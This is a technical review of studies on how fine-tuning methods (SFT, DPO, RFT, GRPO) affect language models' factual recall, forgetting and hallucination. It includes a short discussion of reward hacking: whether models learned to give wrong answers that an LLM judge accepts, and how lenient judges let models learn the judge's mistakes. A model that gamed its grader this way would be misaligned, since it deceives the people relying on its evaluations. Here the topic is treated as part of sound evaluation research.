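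Accuracy was lower when the share of unknown questions was higher, however long training ran. Those sets also contained fewer known questions, which could have explained the result, so the researchers removed the unknown questions and trained again on the rest. When they stopped training at peak accuracy on a separate development set, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, removing the unknown questions made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, models trained with the unknown questions did clearly worse than models trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of unknown questions. The extra epochs did little harm to the models trained without unknown questions.

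The reason is that the model learned unknown facts much more slowly. At the peak, it had learned most of the known training questions but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Unknown facts are slower to learn even though SFT pushes hardest on improbable answers, because an answer the model already half knows needs only a small increase in probability to become the most likely one, while an unknown answer starts with a probability near zero.

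Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the results after each epoch:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the number of known training questions that the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown questions. The formula explains 86% of the variance in accuracy. For a training set that is half unknown questions, it predicts that accuracy falls by about 4.2 points as U rises from 0 to 0.5. Measured accuracy with this mixture also fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

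The regression alone doesn't prove that unknown facts cause the damage, because U also rises with training time. The runs without unknown questions are better evidence, since they trained just as long and lost little accuracy.

Accuracy also fell on seven types of question that were absent from training, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 points on the types used in training. For instance, learning unknown facts about where places are located could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

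### Which known facts help most

Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on one category at a time, again with 6,142 questions.

| Training questions | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly known test questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
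| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

Training on maybe-known questions worked best. With early stopping, a model trained on them answered 69.9% of the maybe-known test questions correctly, compared with 60.1% for a model trained on highly known questions. Both models answered more than 98% of the highly known test questions correctly. A likely reason is that SFT changes little when the model already gives the right answer a probability close to 1. The model can learn more from maybe-known questions, and this seems to help it answer questions about other facts that it recalls unreliably.

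The model trained only on unknown questions still answered 95.6% of the highly known ones correctly when training stopped early. A model can therefore learn the task format from facts it doesn't know without much harm, as long as training is short.

*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) reports a similar pattern with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on three benchmarks, including PopQA. Fine-tuning on lesser-known facts made answers 5–10% less accurate, while fine-tuning on a better-known subset matched or beat fine-tuning on the whole dataset. The paper finds that lesser-known facts do more harm even when the model saw all of them in pre-training.

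In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, only on maybe-known questions and then sorted all the questions again. About 31% of the weakly known questions and 3% of the unknown ones had moved up to maybe known or highly known, although none of them had been in the training data. The figures for Llama 3 8B were 43% and 8%.

Li and colleagues suggest that models can infer some facts from others. It seems at least as likely that training makes facts the model already knows easier to retrieve, since weakly known facts improved far more often than unknown ones. However, 21% of Qwen2's highly known questions and 14% of Llama 3's dropped to a lower category after training. Some questions change category by chance when the same model is tested twice, but Li and colleagues checked for this and attribute much of the change to training.

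### Forgetting known facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown questions and tracked its accuracy on held-out highly known questions. Accuracy peaked at 93% in the first one or two epochs, while the model was learning the format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they left out the unknown questions, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 96%.

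Larger models showed the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B ended at 85–86% accuracy with unknown questions in the training data and 95–97% without them. Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on maybe-known questions fell from about 64% to 43%.

Weakly known facts were an exception. The small model answered 15–17% of questions about these facts correctly before training, about 14% after training on the mixture, and 4–5% after training on highly known facts alone. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practising only well-learned facts makes harder ones less accessible, though they didn't test this explanation. Training only on highly known facts may therefore be a poor choice for a developer who wants the model to recall more.

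### Interference between similar names

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting: SFT teaches the model to answer regardless of what it knows, as Schulman argued; the model runs out of room for facts; or new facts interfere with similar old ones. To compare these explanations, they taught the model which countries some invented places were in. Some of the places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

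The model learned the new facts perfectly whether they used realistic names or random identifiers. After it learned a million new facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with realistic names but by at most 4 points with random identifiers. Another experiment used names that mixed the two styles, with 10,000 facts of each kind. Forgetting rose from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the model's internal representations of the invented names became more similar to those of real cities.

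This is strong evidence that interference causes the forgetting. If the model were running out of room, or if learning any unknown answer did the same harm, random identifiers should have caused about as much forgetting as realistic names. However, the test questions were all about facts the model had known, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a model makes up answers to questions it could never answer, which was Schulman's main concern.

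Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with a simple mathematical model of memory. Each subject has a vector k, and a shared matrix turns this vector into a score for every possible answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the matrix, which in turn changes the score of "Greece" for Milan by

(push towards Greece) × (k for Bergadena · k for Milan)

The dot product is large if the two names have similar representations and close to zero if they don't. Over M new facts, the typical disturbance to an old fact is proportional to η√(M·r/d), where η is the learning rate, r is the average squared overlap with the old fact and d is the number of dimensions. The model forgets the old fact when a wrong answer's score overtakes the right one's. This could explain why maybe-known facts are more fragile, since their right answers probably have a smaller lead. The theory predicts which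 facts are affected more, but not by how much.

### Learning new facts with less forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues' main proposed remedy is self-distillation. They first train the model on known questions for one epoch, so that it learns the format, and save a copy. They then train on all the questions with an added penalty, the KL divergence between the copy's token probabilities and the current model's. The model has to learn the new answers while otherwise changing its predictions as little as possible.

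With this penalty, held-out accuracy ended at 91%, compared with 78% under ordinary SFT. The model still learned 93% of the new facts, against 95% without the penalty. Four methods that limit changes to the parameters themselves worked less well, with held-out accuracy ending at 80–83% under their best settings. One of these was LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of the full model.

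If the model doesn't need to learn new facts, developers can try to limit forgetting by updating only its attention layers, which move information between tokens, and freezing the rest. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this kept held-out accuracy at 93% but let the model learn only 1% of the new facts. The result may not carry over to larger models, because training all the attention parameters still caused forgetting in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, according to the paper's appendix.

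Both remedies also helped on a more realistic task. Kaplan and colleagues trained the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses. Factual accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary SFT, 1.7 points below with self-distillation and 0.9 points below with attention-only training. An LLM judge preferred the model's responses 51% of the time after ordinary SFT, 52% after self-distillation and 47% after attention-only training.

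### Where in the model the damage occurs

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies and then fine-tuned them on new people. Within a few hundred steps, the models lost much of what they knew about the original people while learning very little about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the models recover later but didn't prevent the initial loss.

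Attention patterns hardly changed during this collapse. Zucchet and colleagues also reproduced the main effects in a simple network with no attention. They conclude that new facts mostly corrupt the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and store many of the model's associations. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that training only the feed-forward layers causes as much forgetting as training the whole model.

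*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did find a change in attention. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-1.5B facts about invented people, such as their university and birth year, and then fine-tuned it on questions about them. When all the training questions about one attribute concerned unknown facts, accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half. Attention to the person's name also fell. With a penalty added to keep the attention layers' outputs stable, accuracy on that attribute fell much less, which suggests that the attention change was partly responsible.

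The theoretical argument in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* supports the same conclusion. If a model can't connect a name with the reference answer, it can still lower its training loss by ignoring the name and giving an answer that is plausible for that type of question. Zucchet and colleagues may have reached a different conclusion because their models were much smaller and had trained only on biographies. It's also possible that both kinds of damage occur.

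Dang and colleagues found that the distribution of unknown facts matters as well as their number. When they replaced a few of the questions about an attribute with unknown ones and kept the rest, accuracy fell slowly. When they removed the rest, so the model saw only unknown facts about that attribute, accuracy fell sharply even when there were few of them. A dataset with a low overall share of unknown facts can therefore still lower accuracy if all its facts about one attribute are unknown.

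### How unfamiliar examples shape wrong answers

The experiments so far mostly measure how much a model forgets of what it knew. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that when a model doesn't know the answer, it falls back on a "blind guess", the distribution of answers that would have minimized the training loss on unfamiliar examples if the model had ignored the questions. For example, if 30% of the unfamiliar birthplace questions in a training set have the answer "London", a model should tend to answer "London" about 30% of the time when asked where someone it doesn't know was born.

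They tested this with Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. They trained one model on data in which the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. For a second model, the answers to familiar questions were still evenly spread, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models tended to predict the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second model's approached half B and half C.

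Kang and colleagues then trained models with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. A correct answer earned a reward of 2 and a wrong one −3. When abstaining also earned −3, the models guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining earned 0, they abstained more often as questions became less familiar. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, answering has a higher expected reward only if the model has more than a 60% chance of being right.

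These results support Schulman's claim that reinforcement learning can teach a model when to answer, but only if the reward is lower for a wrong answer than for an abstention. They also show that SFT doesn't have to teach guessing, because training a model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions changes its default response to them.

Models can also make up answers before any fine-tuning. The models that Zucchet and colleagues trained from scratch gave overconfident answers about people absent from their training data as soon as they began to learn facts about other people.

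### Choosing the training data and when to stop

SFT can teach a model the format of a task and improve its use of facts that it recalls unreliably. The risk comes mainly from training long enough to learn many unknown facts. Early stopping is the simplest protection, but Gekhman and colleagues note that it may work less well on a mixture of tasks with different best stopping points. The right number of epochs also varies between set-ups. Dang and colleagues saw severe damage after three epochs, which is earlier than the best stopping point in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments.

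Developers can also remove unknown questions before training, though this requires sampling many answers per question and comparing them with a reference answer. The results for maybe-known and weakly known facts suggest that developers shouldn't keep only the highly known questions.

The order of the data also matters. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts first and known facts last. When known facts made up the last 20% of the data, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts, and clearly more accurate than one trained on the same data shuffled. Ending with known facts improved accuracy even when they made up only 5% of the data.

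RFT does some of this filtering automatically, because it drops questions on which every sample fails, and this excludes most unknown facts. But it keeps the highly known questions, from which the model has little left to learn.

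## Four methods trained on the same closed-book questions

Yang and colleagues compared SFT, DPO, iterated RFT and GRPO by training the same models on the same factual questions with each method. The methods differ in whether they use fresh samples and whether they use negative gradients, two factors that Tajwar and colleagues had studied for preference training.

On Natural Questions, GRPO raised accuracy far more than the other three methods. Yang and colleagues conclude that sampling from the current model and learning from wrong answers together caused the larger gain. GRPO's lead is too large to be chance, but the training runs differ in too many other ways to establish that these two factors caused it.

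### Models, questions and scoring

The main experiments used three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo 2 7B. The models were prompted to answer with a single entity, as concisely as possible, without reasoning first. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model's reasoning along with its answers, so excluding the reasoning meant that any gain could only come from the answers.

Each model trained on one benchmark at a time. The training sets had 10,000 questions each for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, 5,000 for PopQA and 2,000 for SimpleQA.

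Yang and colleagues then removed test questions about facts that were also in the training set. For each test question, they looked up the ten most similar training questions, kept those above a similarity threshold, and used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to check whether any were about the same fact. A question about the year the *Titanic* sank and one about when it "went down" count as the same fact. Questions about who wrote the Harry Potter books and who created Hermione Granger have the same answer, but they count as different facts because their subjects differ.

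The filter removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions (9%), 5% in TriviaQA, 4% in PopQA and almost none in SimpleQA. An earlier audit suggests that it removed most of the repeats. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found that 32.5% of Natural Questions test questions had a paraphrase in the full training set of about 79,000 questions. Those test questions had an average of 2.8 paraphrases each. A random sample of 10,000 training questions should therefore include a paraphrase of at most about 10% of the test questions, which is close to the 9% that Yang and colleagues removed.

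Repeated answers are more common than repeated questions. Lewis and colleagues found that 64% of test answers in Natural Questions and 72% in TriviaQA also appeared somewhere in the full training sets. The shares must be lower for a sample of 10,000, but not zero. Shared answers can raise a score without any improvement in recall. When they fine-tuned BART, an older and smaller language model, it correctly answered 10.2% of the new questions in Natural Questions if the answer had appeared in training and 0.8% if it hadn't. Still, shared answers are unlikely to explain GRPO's lead, because SFT trains on the reference answers directly and gained nothing on Natural Questions.

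Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also served as the LLM judge. It scored the test answers and supplied the rewards for GRPO, so GRPO directly optimized for high scores from the same model that was used to evaluate it.

### How the four arms worked

| Method | Source of correct answers | Use of wrong answers | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Dataset | None | Never |
| DPO | Dataset | The starting model's most frequent wrong answer is the rejected one | Never |
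| RFT | Current model; one correct answer kept out of five | Discarded | Once per pass, for up to 15 passes |
| GRPO | Current model; every correct answer in a group of five | Lowered in probability if the group also has a correct one | Every batch, for 8 passes |

For DPO, Yang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question from the starting model and used the most common wrong one as the rejected answer. The preferred answer was always the reference answer, even if the model had never produced it.

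RFT used a randomly chosen correct answer to each question as its training target. Training stopped early if validation accuracy did not improve for five rounds in a row.

GRPO gave each rollout a reward of 1 or 0 and used the same settings for every model and benchmark. Its KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, compared with 0.04 in Shao and colleagues' mathematics experiments, so the model was much freer to move away from its starting point.

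RFT had a larger sampling budget than GRPO. It could draw 750,000 answers over 15 rounds on 10,000 questions, while GRPO drew 400,000 over eight passes. But RFT trained on at most one answer in five, and its samples became much staler before they were replaced. If each GRPO batch held 128 questions, GRPO collected new samples about 625 times during training, compared with at most 15 times for RFT.

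### Accuracy on Natural Questions

The results for Llama-3.1-8B show the largest contrast between the methods.

| Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2% | |
| SFT | 29.5% | −0.7 |
| DPO | 30.5% | +0.3 |
| RFT | 36.7% | +6.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 46.4% | +16.2 |

With 3,300 test questions, each of these figures has a standard error of just under one point. The changes for SFT and DPO are therefore too small to distinguish from zero, while those for RFT and GRPO are far too large to be sampling error. RFT's gain was about 40% of GRPO's.

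GRPO also raised the other two models' accuracy on Natural Questions, from 22.8% to 36.9% for OLMo and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen.

However, the gains from reinforcement learning on Natural Questions are unusually large. The three models improved by 54–62% relative to their starting accuracy, while Yang and colleagues report an average relative gain of about 27% across models and benchmarks. Part of the reason is that a high starting accuracy limits the possible relative gain. Llama started at 64% on TriviaQA, so a relative gain of 54% would have taken it to nearly 99%. On SimpleQA, the models get so few questions right that most groups of five answers contain no correct one, which leaves GRPO with nothing to reinforce.

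### Training curves and the collapse of RFT

Yang and colleagues also tracked accuracy on the training and test questions during each run on Natural Questions. The curves show that the weaker methods failed in different ways.

SFT quickly reached high accuracy on the training questions, but its test accuracy barely changed. The models learned the facts in the training set without getting better at recalling others. Gekhman and colleagues' results would predict this for a dataset with many facts the model can't recall.

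DPO's curves stayed flat for all three models, so it failed to learn even the training questions. This result is weak evidence about off-policy contrastive training in general, because DPO may only have needed a higher learning rate or a different β. Failure on new questions would indicate a generalization problem only if DPO had first learned the training questions.

RFT made small gains on Qwen and OLMo. On Llama, test accuracy rose to an early peak and then collapsed. The 36.7% in the table is presumably close to that peak, because early stopping is meant to select a good checkpoint. Yang and colleagues blame the collapse on the lack of negative examples, though they didn't test this by adding negative examples to RFT without changing anything else.

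GRPO's test accuracy rose in all three models and stayed up. Each curve plots accuracy against the fraction of that method's own training run completed, so the curves don't show which method learns fastest.

### Voting, reasoning and other benchmarks

It would take less compute to draw out a model's knowledge by changing how it produces answers than by training it. Yang and colleagues tried majority voting, which samples many answers and returns the most common one. Voting over 8, 16, 32 or 64 samples made no meaningful difference. When a short answer is the model's most probable one, it is also likely to win a vote. If the model answers The Stone Roses half the time and Oasis a tenth of the time, taking more samples only makes The Stone Roses more likely to win.

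They also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason in writing before it answers. They prompted the model to recall relevant facts step by step and avoid answering too early. On average, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better answering directly than the untrained models did with either voting or chain-of-thought prompting.

After training on one benchmark, all three models also improved on almost all of the others, again with repeated facts removed from the test questions. The one consistent exception was SimpleQA, where gains were limited. Yang and colleagues attribute this to SimpleQA's difficulty, since it asks mostly about facts that models of this size may not have.

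Transfer to other benchmarks makes it unlikely that GRPO merely learned which answers are common in one dataset. It doesn't rule out a change in how the models phrase their answers. Every benchmark used the same kind of short answer and the same judge, so phrasing that makes answers easier to grade on Natural Questions would also make them easier to grade on TriviaQA.

### How much of the gain is clearer phrasing

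Yang and colleagues checked their judge on 200 answers, 100 from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after, which allow a rough estimate of this effect. Llama and Qwen gave these answers to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and five models besides the judge also graded them.

| Grader | Accepted before | Accepted after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56 | 64 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (the training judge) | 45 | 59 | 14 |
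| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43 | 57 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 55 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41 | 47 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51 | 60 | 9 |

None of the models accepted an answer that people had rejected. Yang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the gains don't come from reward hacking, meaning that the trained models didn't learn to give wrong answers that the judge would accept. The evidence for that is good, because people rejected 80 of the 200 answers, and a judge that accepted more than about 4% of wrong answers would probably have accepted at least one of them.

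But a score can also rise because the judge rejects fewer right answers. The share of right answers that the training judge rejected fell from 20% to 8%. Yang and colleagues note that the trained models' answers seem more definite and easier to assess.

Applying these two rates to Llama's results on Natural Questions gives a corrected accuracy of about 38% before GRPO and 50% after. The gain shrinks from 16 points to about 13. By this estimate, roughly a fifth of the measured gain comes from answers that are easier to grade, and the rest comes from more correct answers.

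This estimate comes from a small sample and could be well off. The 8-point rise in the human count has a standard error of about 7 points, and the fall in the judge's miss rate could be due to chance. The sample also mixes two models and two benchmarks. Regrading a few thousand answers, either by hand or with one of the judges that agreed more closely with people, would give a much firmer estimate.

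The correction is unlikely to remove GRPO's lead over RFT. Even if RFT's answers were as hard to grade as the untrained model's, its corrected accuracy would be about 46%, still below GRPO's 50%.

The choice of judge can strongly affect the form of a model's answers. In a separate experiment, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with rewards from several judges. With one judge, based on OLMo 2 13B, Llama began to answer Natural Questions in full sentences. Its answers to new questions became twice as long, and it correctly answered about a third of the new questions it had previously got wrong.

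Yue and Vance read 14 of these answers. Most simply corrected a year or a place, and the grader had been lenient in accepting a few others. A change of form may therefore help a model find the right answer as well as help a judge recognize it. Yang and colleagues' prompt asked for a single entity, so the form of the answers could change less.

### Why SFT did well on PopQA

On PopQA, SFT gained nearly as much as reinforcement learning. This is evidence against the general claim that off-policy, positive-only training can't improve recall.

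One possible reason is that PopQA's questions come from 16 templates. Yang and colleagues split the questions at random, so the same templates appear in both the training and test sets. The 5,000 training questions give an average of about 300 examples per template. From these, SFT can teach the model what kind of answer each template calls for and which answers are common.

Guessing also works well on some of these templates. *When Not to Trust Language Models* reports that models did well on questions about countries and sports even when the subject was obscure, which suggests that they were using surface clues. For example, a model can often guess which country a village is in from the village's name alone. Such guessing helps much less on Natural Questions, which consists of search queries on many subjects.

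Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They could have done so by training on some of the templates and testing on the rest. If SFT's gain disappeared and GRPO's remained, SFT had mostly learned the templates. If both gains disappeared, GRPO had probably learned them too.

SFT may also have improved recall on PopQA, since Gekhman and colleagues found that training a model on facts it recalls unreliably helps it recall other such facts. Whichever explanation is right, most of the gain on this benchmark did not require fresh samples or training on wrong answers.

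### Are fresh samples and wrong answers jointly responsible?

Llama's results on Natural Questions do fit Yang and colleagues' conclusion. Training on wrong answers and using on-policy data each appear to help more when combined. Wrong answers add only 1.0 point when the data are off-policy (DPO compared with SFT), but 9.7 points when they are on-policy (GRPO compared with RFT). On-policy data add 7.2 points without wrong answers (RFT compared with SFT) and 15.9 points with them (GRPO compared with DPO).

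That reading assumes the methods differ in no other way. But SFT and DPO take their correct answers from the dataset, while RFT and GRPO take them from the model. Switching from SFT or DPO to RFT or GRPO therefore also changes how the correct answers are worded, which facts are trained on, and how fresh the samples are. Static RFT would have helped separate these effects, but the comparison didn't include it.

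#### The missing online DPO arm

The comparison also did not include online DPO, which builds its pairs from the current model's own right and wrong answers. Like GRPO, online DPO uses fresh samples and contrasts right answers with wrong ones, but it has a different loss. If it had matched GRPO, the evidence that fresh samples and contrast matter would be much stronger.

Experiments on mathematics suggest that it might have. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on its own correct and incorrect solutions and varied how often they collected new ones. They tested the models on Math500, a set of 500 problems.

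| Training | New samples | Accuracy on Math500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7% |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1% |

The differences among the last four rows are within the noise. Offline DPO did clearly worse, even though it also trained on the model's own solutions. On general instructions, online DPO again did far better than offline DPO, and it did about as well as GRPO or better.

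These results support the idea that fresh samples and contrast work well together under more than one loss. They also cast doubt on Yang and colleagues' DPO arm, where offline DPO gained almost nothing, since it gained 6 points in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. The tasks are very different, but the preferred answers also came from different sources, the model in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments and the dataset in Yang and colleagues'. The dataset answers may often have been ones that the model would hardly ever give.

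Online DPO might not do as well on factual questions. In another comparison on mathematics, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that DPO with repeatedly refreshed pairs averaged 48.8% on three benchmarks, compared with 56.3% for GRPO.

#### Was it the wrong answers?

GRPO's 9.7-point lead over RFT is the strongest evidence in Yang and colleagues' results that contrasting right and wrong answers helps. Both methods train on the model's own answers, but only GRPO also learns from the wrong ones.

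The gap is surprisingly large, because when samples are fresh, contrast changes only the variance of the updates on a question, not their average direction. If contrast did cause the gap, it did so through that variance or through the effects of stale samples. Otherwise, the gap must come from other differences between RFT and GRPO. RFT kept only one correct answer per question, which gives hard questions more relative weight than GRPO does. It also refreshed its samples much less often and used different training software and a different stopping rule. GRPO had a KL penalty and clipping.

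The slow refresh rate may not be the main problem. If RFT used the same batch size as GRPO, one pass over the data took fewer than 80 updates, and Lanchantin and colleagues found no loss in performance when they refreshed every 100 updates. But their method was contrastive, and positive-only training may be more sensitive to stale samples, which pull the model towards the older version that produced them.

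Xiong and colleagues made a closer comparison on mathematics. Their positive-only method, RAFT, is a form of iterated RFT that keeps every correct solution and collects new ones after every 1,024 problems. RAFT++ adds importance weights and clipping, so its main difference from GRPO is that it doesn't train on wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
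|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT (positive-only) | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ (positive-only) | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

In mathematics, RAFT achieved 84–88% of GRPO's gain and RAFT++ achieved 95–99%, far more than the 40% that RFT achieved on Natural Questions. Training only on positive samples can therefore come very close to GRPO when the rest of the set-up is similar, at least in mathematics.

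Xiong and colleagues found one advantage for GRPO. Positive-only training improved faster at first, but GRPO eventually overtook it. Positive-only training quickly reduced the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over different outputs, so the model found fewer new solutions. A similar loss of variety could have limited RFT on factual questions, where the model can learn from a rare correct answer only if it appears in the samples. But this would explain a plateau better than the sharp collapse on Llama.

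Training on wrong answers can also hurt performance. Xiong and colleagues found that this happened with plain policy gradient when every sampled solution to a problem was wrong. GRPO automatically ignores such problems, which accounted for most of its advantage over plain policy gradient. Learning from wrong answers therefore seems to help only when the model has a right answer to compare them with.

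There is also conflicting evidence from factual questions. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) found that contrast added little once the samples were fresh.

This evidence supports on-policy sampling more strongly than contrast. Yang and colleagues show that GRPO beat one version of RFT by a wide margin, but not that it won because it used wrong answers. A cleaner test would keep the GRPO arm the same except for giving wrong rollouts a coefficient of zero.

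### A similar experiment with no gain in recall

Reinforcement learning doesn't always improve recall, even with similar models and questions. Yue and Vance trained their models either to answer or to say "I don't know". Afterwards they blocked "I don't know", so that the models had to give their best answer to every new question. Even when the reward came from an answer key, from a much stronger model or from a judge that could see the reference, average accuracy stayed within half a point of the untrained models'. (This leaves out a few runs in which the models had stopped answering almost entirely.)

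Their training was much lighter and had a different aim.

| | Yang and colleagues, Natural Questions | Yue and Vance |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 10,000 | 750 |
| Rollouts in total | 400,000 | 30,720 |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Reward for "I don't know" | 0 | 0.5 |

Yue and Vance also used LoRA instead of training the full model. Any of these differences could explain why recall didn't improve. A model with fewer rollouts has fewer chances to produce a right answer that it rarely gives. If it gets half a point for abstaining, it can raise its reward on a hard question without finding the answer. A strong KL penalty keeps its answers close to the ones it gave before training.

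Weakening the penalty alone does not reliably improve accuracy. Yue and Vance removed it in a few runs on TriviaQA with a lenient judge that often rewarded wrong answers. Qwen's accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, while Llama's fell from 75% to 39%. A loose penalty lets the model learn more from its reward, including the judge's mistakes. Yang and colleagues' gains therefore probably depended on a judge that was given the reference answer and almost never accepted a wrong one.

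## Which facts reinforcement learning recovers, and from which training questions

GRPO raised accuracy on test questions whose facts were not in the training data. The trained models may have become better at recalling facts they already stored, or at guessing. Yang and colleagues argue that the main effect is better recall, based on which wrong answers the training corrected, how often the right answers had already appeared in samples, and which training questions produced the gain.

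### Facts that models hold but rarely produce

Better access can help only if models hold facts they don't normally give. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the reference answer if it wasn't among them.

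They measured knowledge of a fact by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and counting how often a score ranked the right one higher. The external scores were the model's probability of generating the answer, with or without an adjustment for length, and its probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier they trained to predict from the model's intermediate calculations whether an answer is right. They say the model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than every external score.

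The probe did better than the best external score for all three models on all four types of question. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

In one example, the question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Gemma never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranked that answer above all the wrong ones.

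On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the model never produced the reference answer but the probe ranked it first. Choosing the sample with the highest probe score raised accuracy to 23.7%, from 21.2% under greedy decoding. If the reference answer had always been among the candidates, the same method would have reached 32.0%.

Probes can make knowledge look more hidden than it is. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed from its premises. A probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 96% of the time, but the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. The model was biased towards "yes", and correcting for this with a single number raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%.

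This kind of bias can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change the ranking. However, Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote out their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness about as well as a probe did, or better. Short names leave less room for such clues, but comparing a probe with these features would strengthen the case for hidden facts.

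### Which wrong answers training repairs

Yang and colleagues took the test questions that each model got wrong under greedy decoding before training. To measure how accessible the right answer was, they drew 128 samples from the model before training and counted how many were correct. The repair rate is the share of these questions that the model got right under greedy decoding after GRPO. The table gives the rates for Natural Questions.

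| Correct answers in 128 samples before training | Repair rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | About 52% |
| 65 or more | About 84% |

The rate rose steeply with accessibility in all three models, and the pattern was similar on TriviaQA. In the Boardwalk example, Oasis has a probability of 10%, so it would appear in about 13 of 128 samples. A question like that would have about an even chance of repair.

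Training can't have done this just by making the models more confident. If The Stone Roses is the most likely answer, concentrating probability on it makes the error worse. Training has to change how the models rank the answers, and it did so on questions that were not in the training data. The large net gain in accuracy rules out random changes to the ranking as the main cause, because those would spoil right answers as well as repair wrong ones.

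The top row of the table is harder to interpret. An answer that never appears in 128 samples may still have a small probability, and Yang and colleagues take these repairs as a sign that the facts were stored but deeply suppressed. Some could be lucky guesses. Others could be answers that were already right before training but that the judge had rejected for their wording. The judge rejected fewer correct answers this way after the model was trained.

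Wording may also matter in the bottom row, where greedy decoding fails even though more than half of the samples are right. This can happen when the right answer has several wordings that start with different tokens, so that a wrong answer has the most probable first token. Training can fix such an error by making one correct wording more likely.

### Pass@k before and after training

Repair rates only cover greedy answers. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured pass@k with up to 256 samples per question.

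After training, one or two samples found the right answer about as often as 16 or 32 samples had before. The advantage shrank as the number of samples, k, grew, and by k = 256 the model did nearly as well before training as after. The same happened on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. Yang and colleagues conclude that training mostly took right answers that had been unlikely and made them the model's most likely answers, and that it added few new ones.

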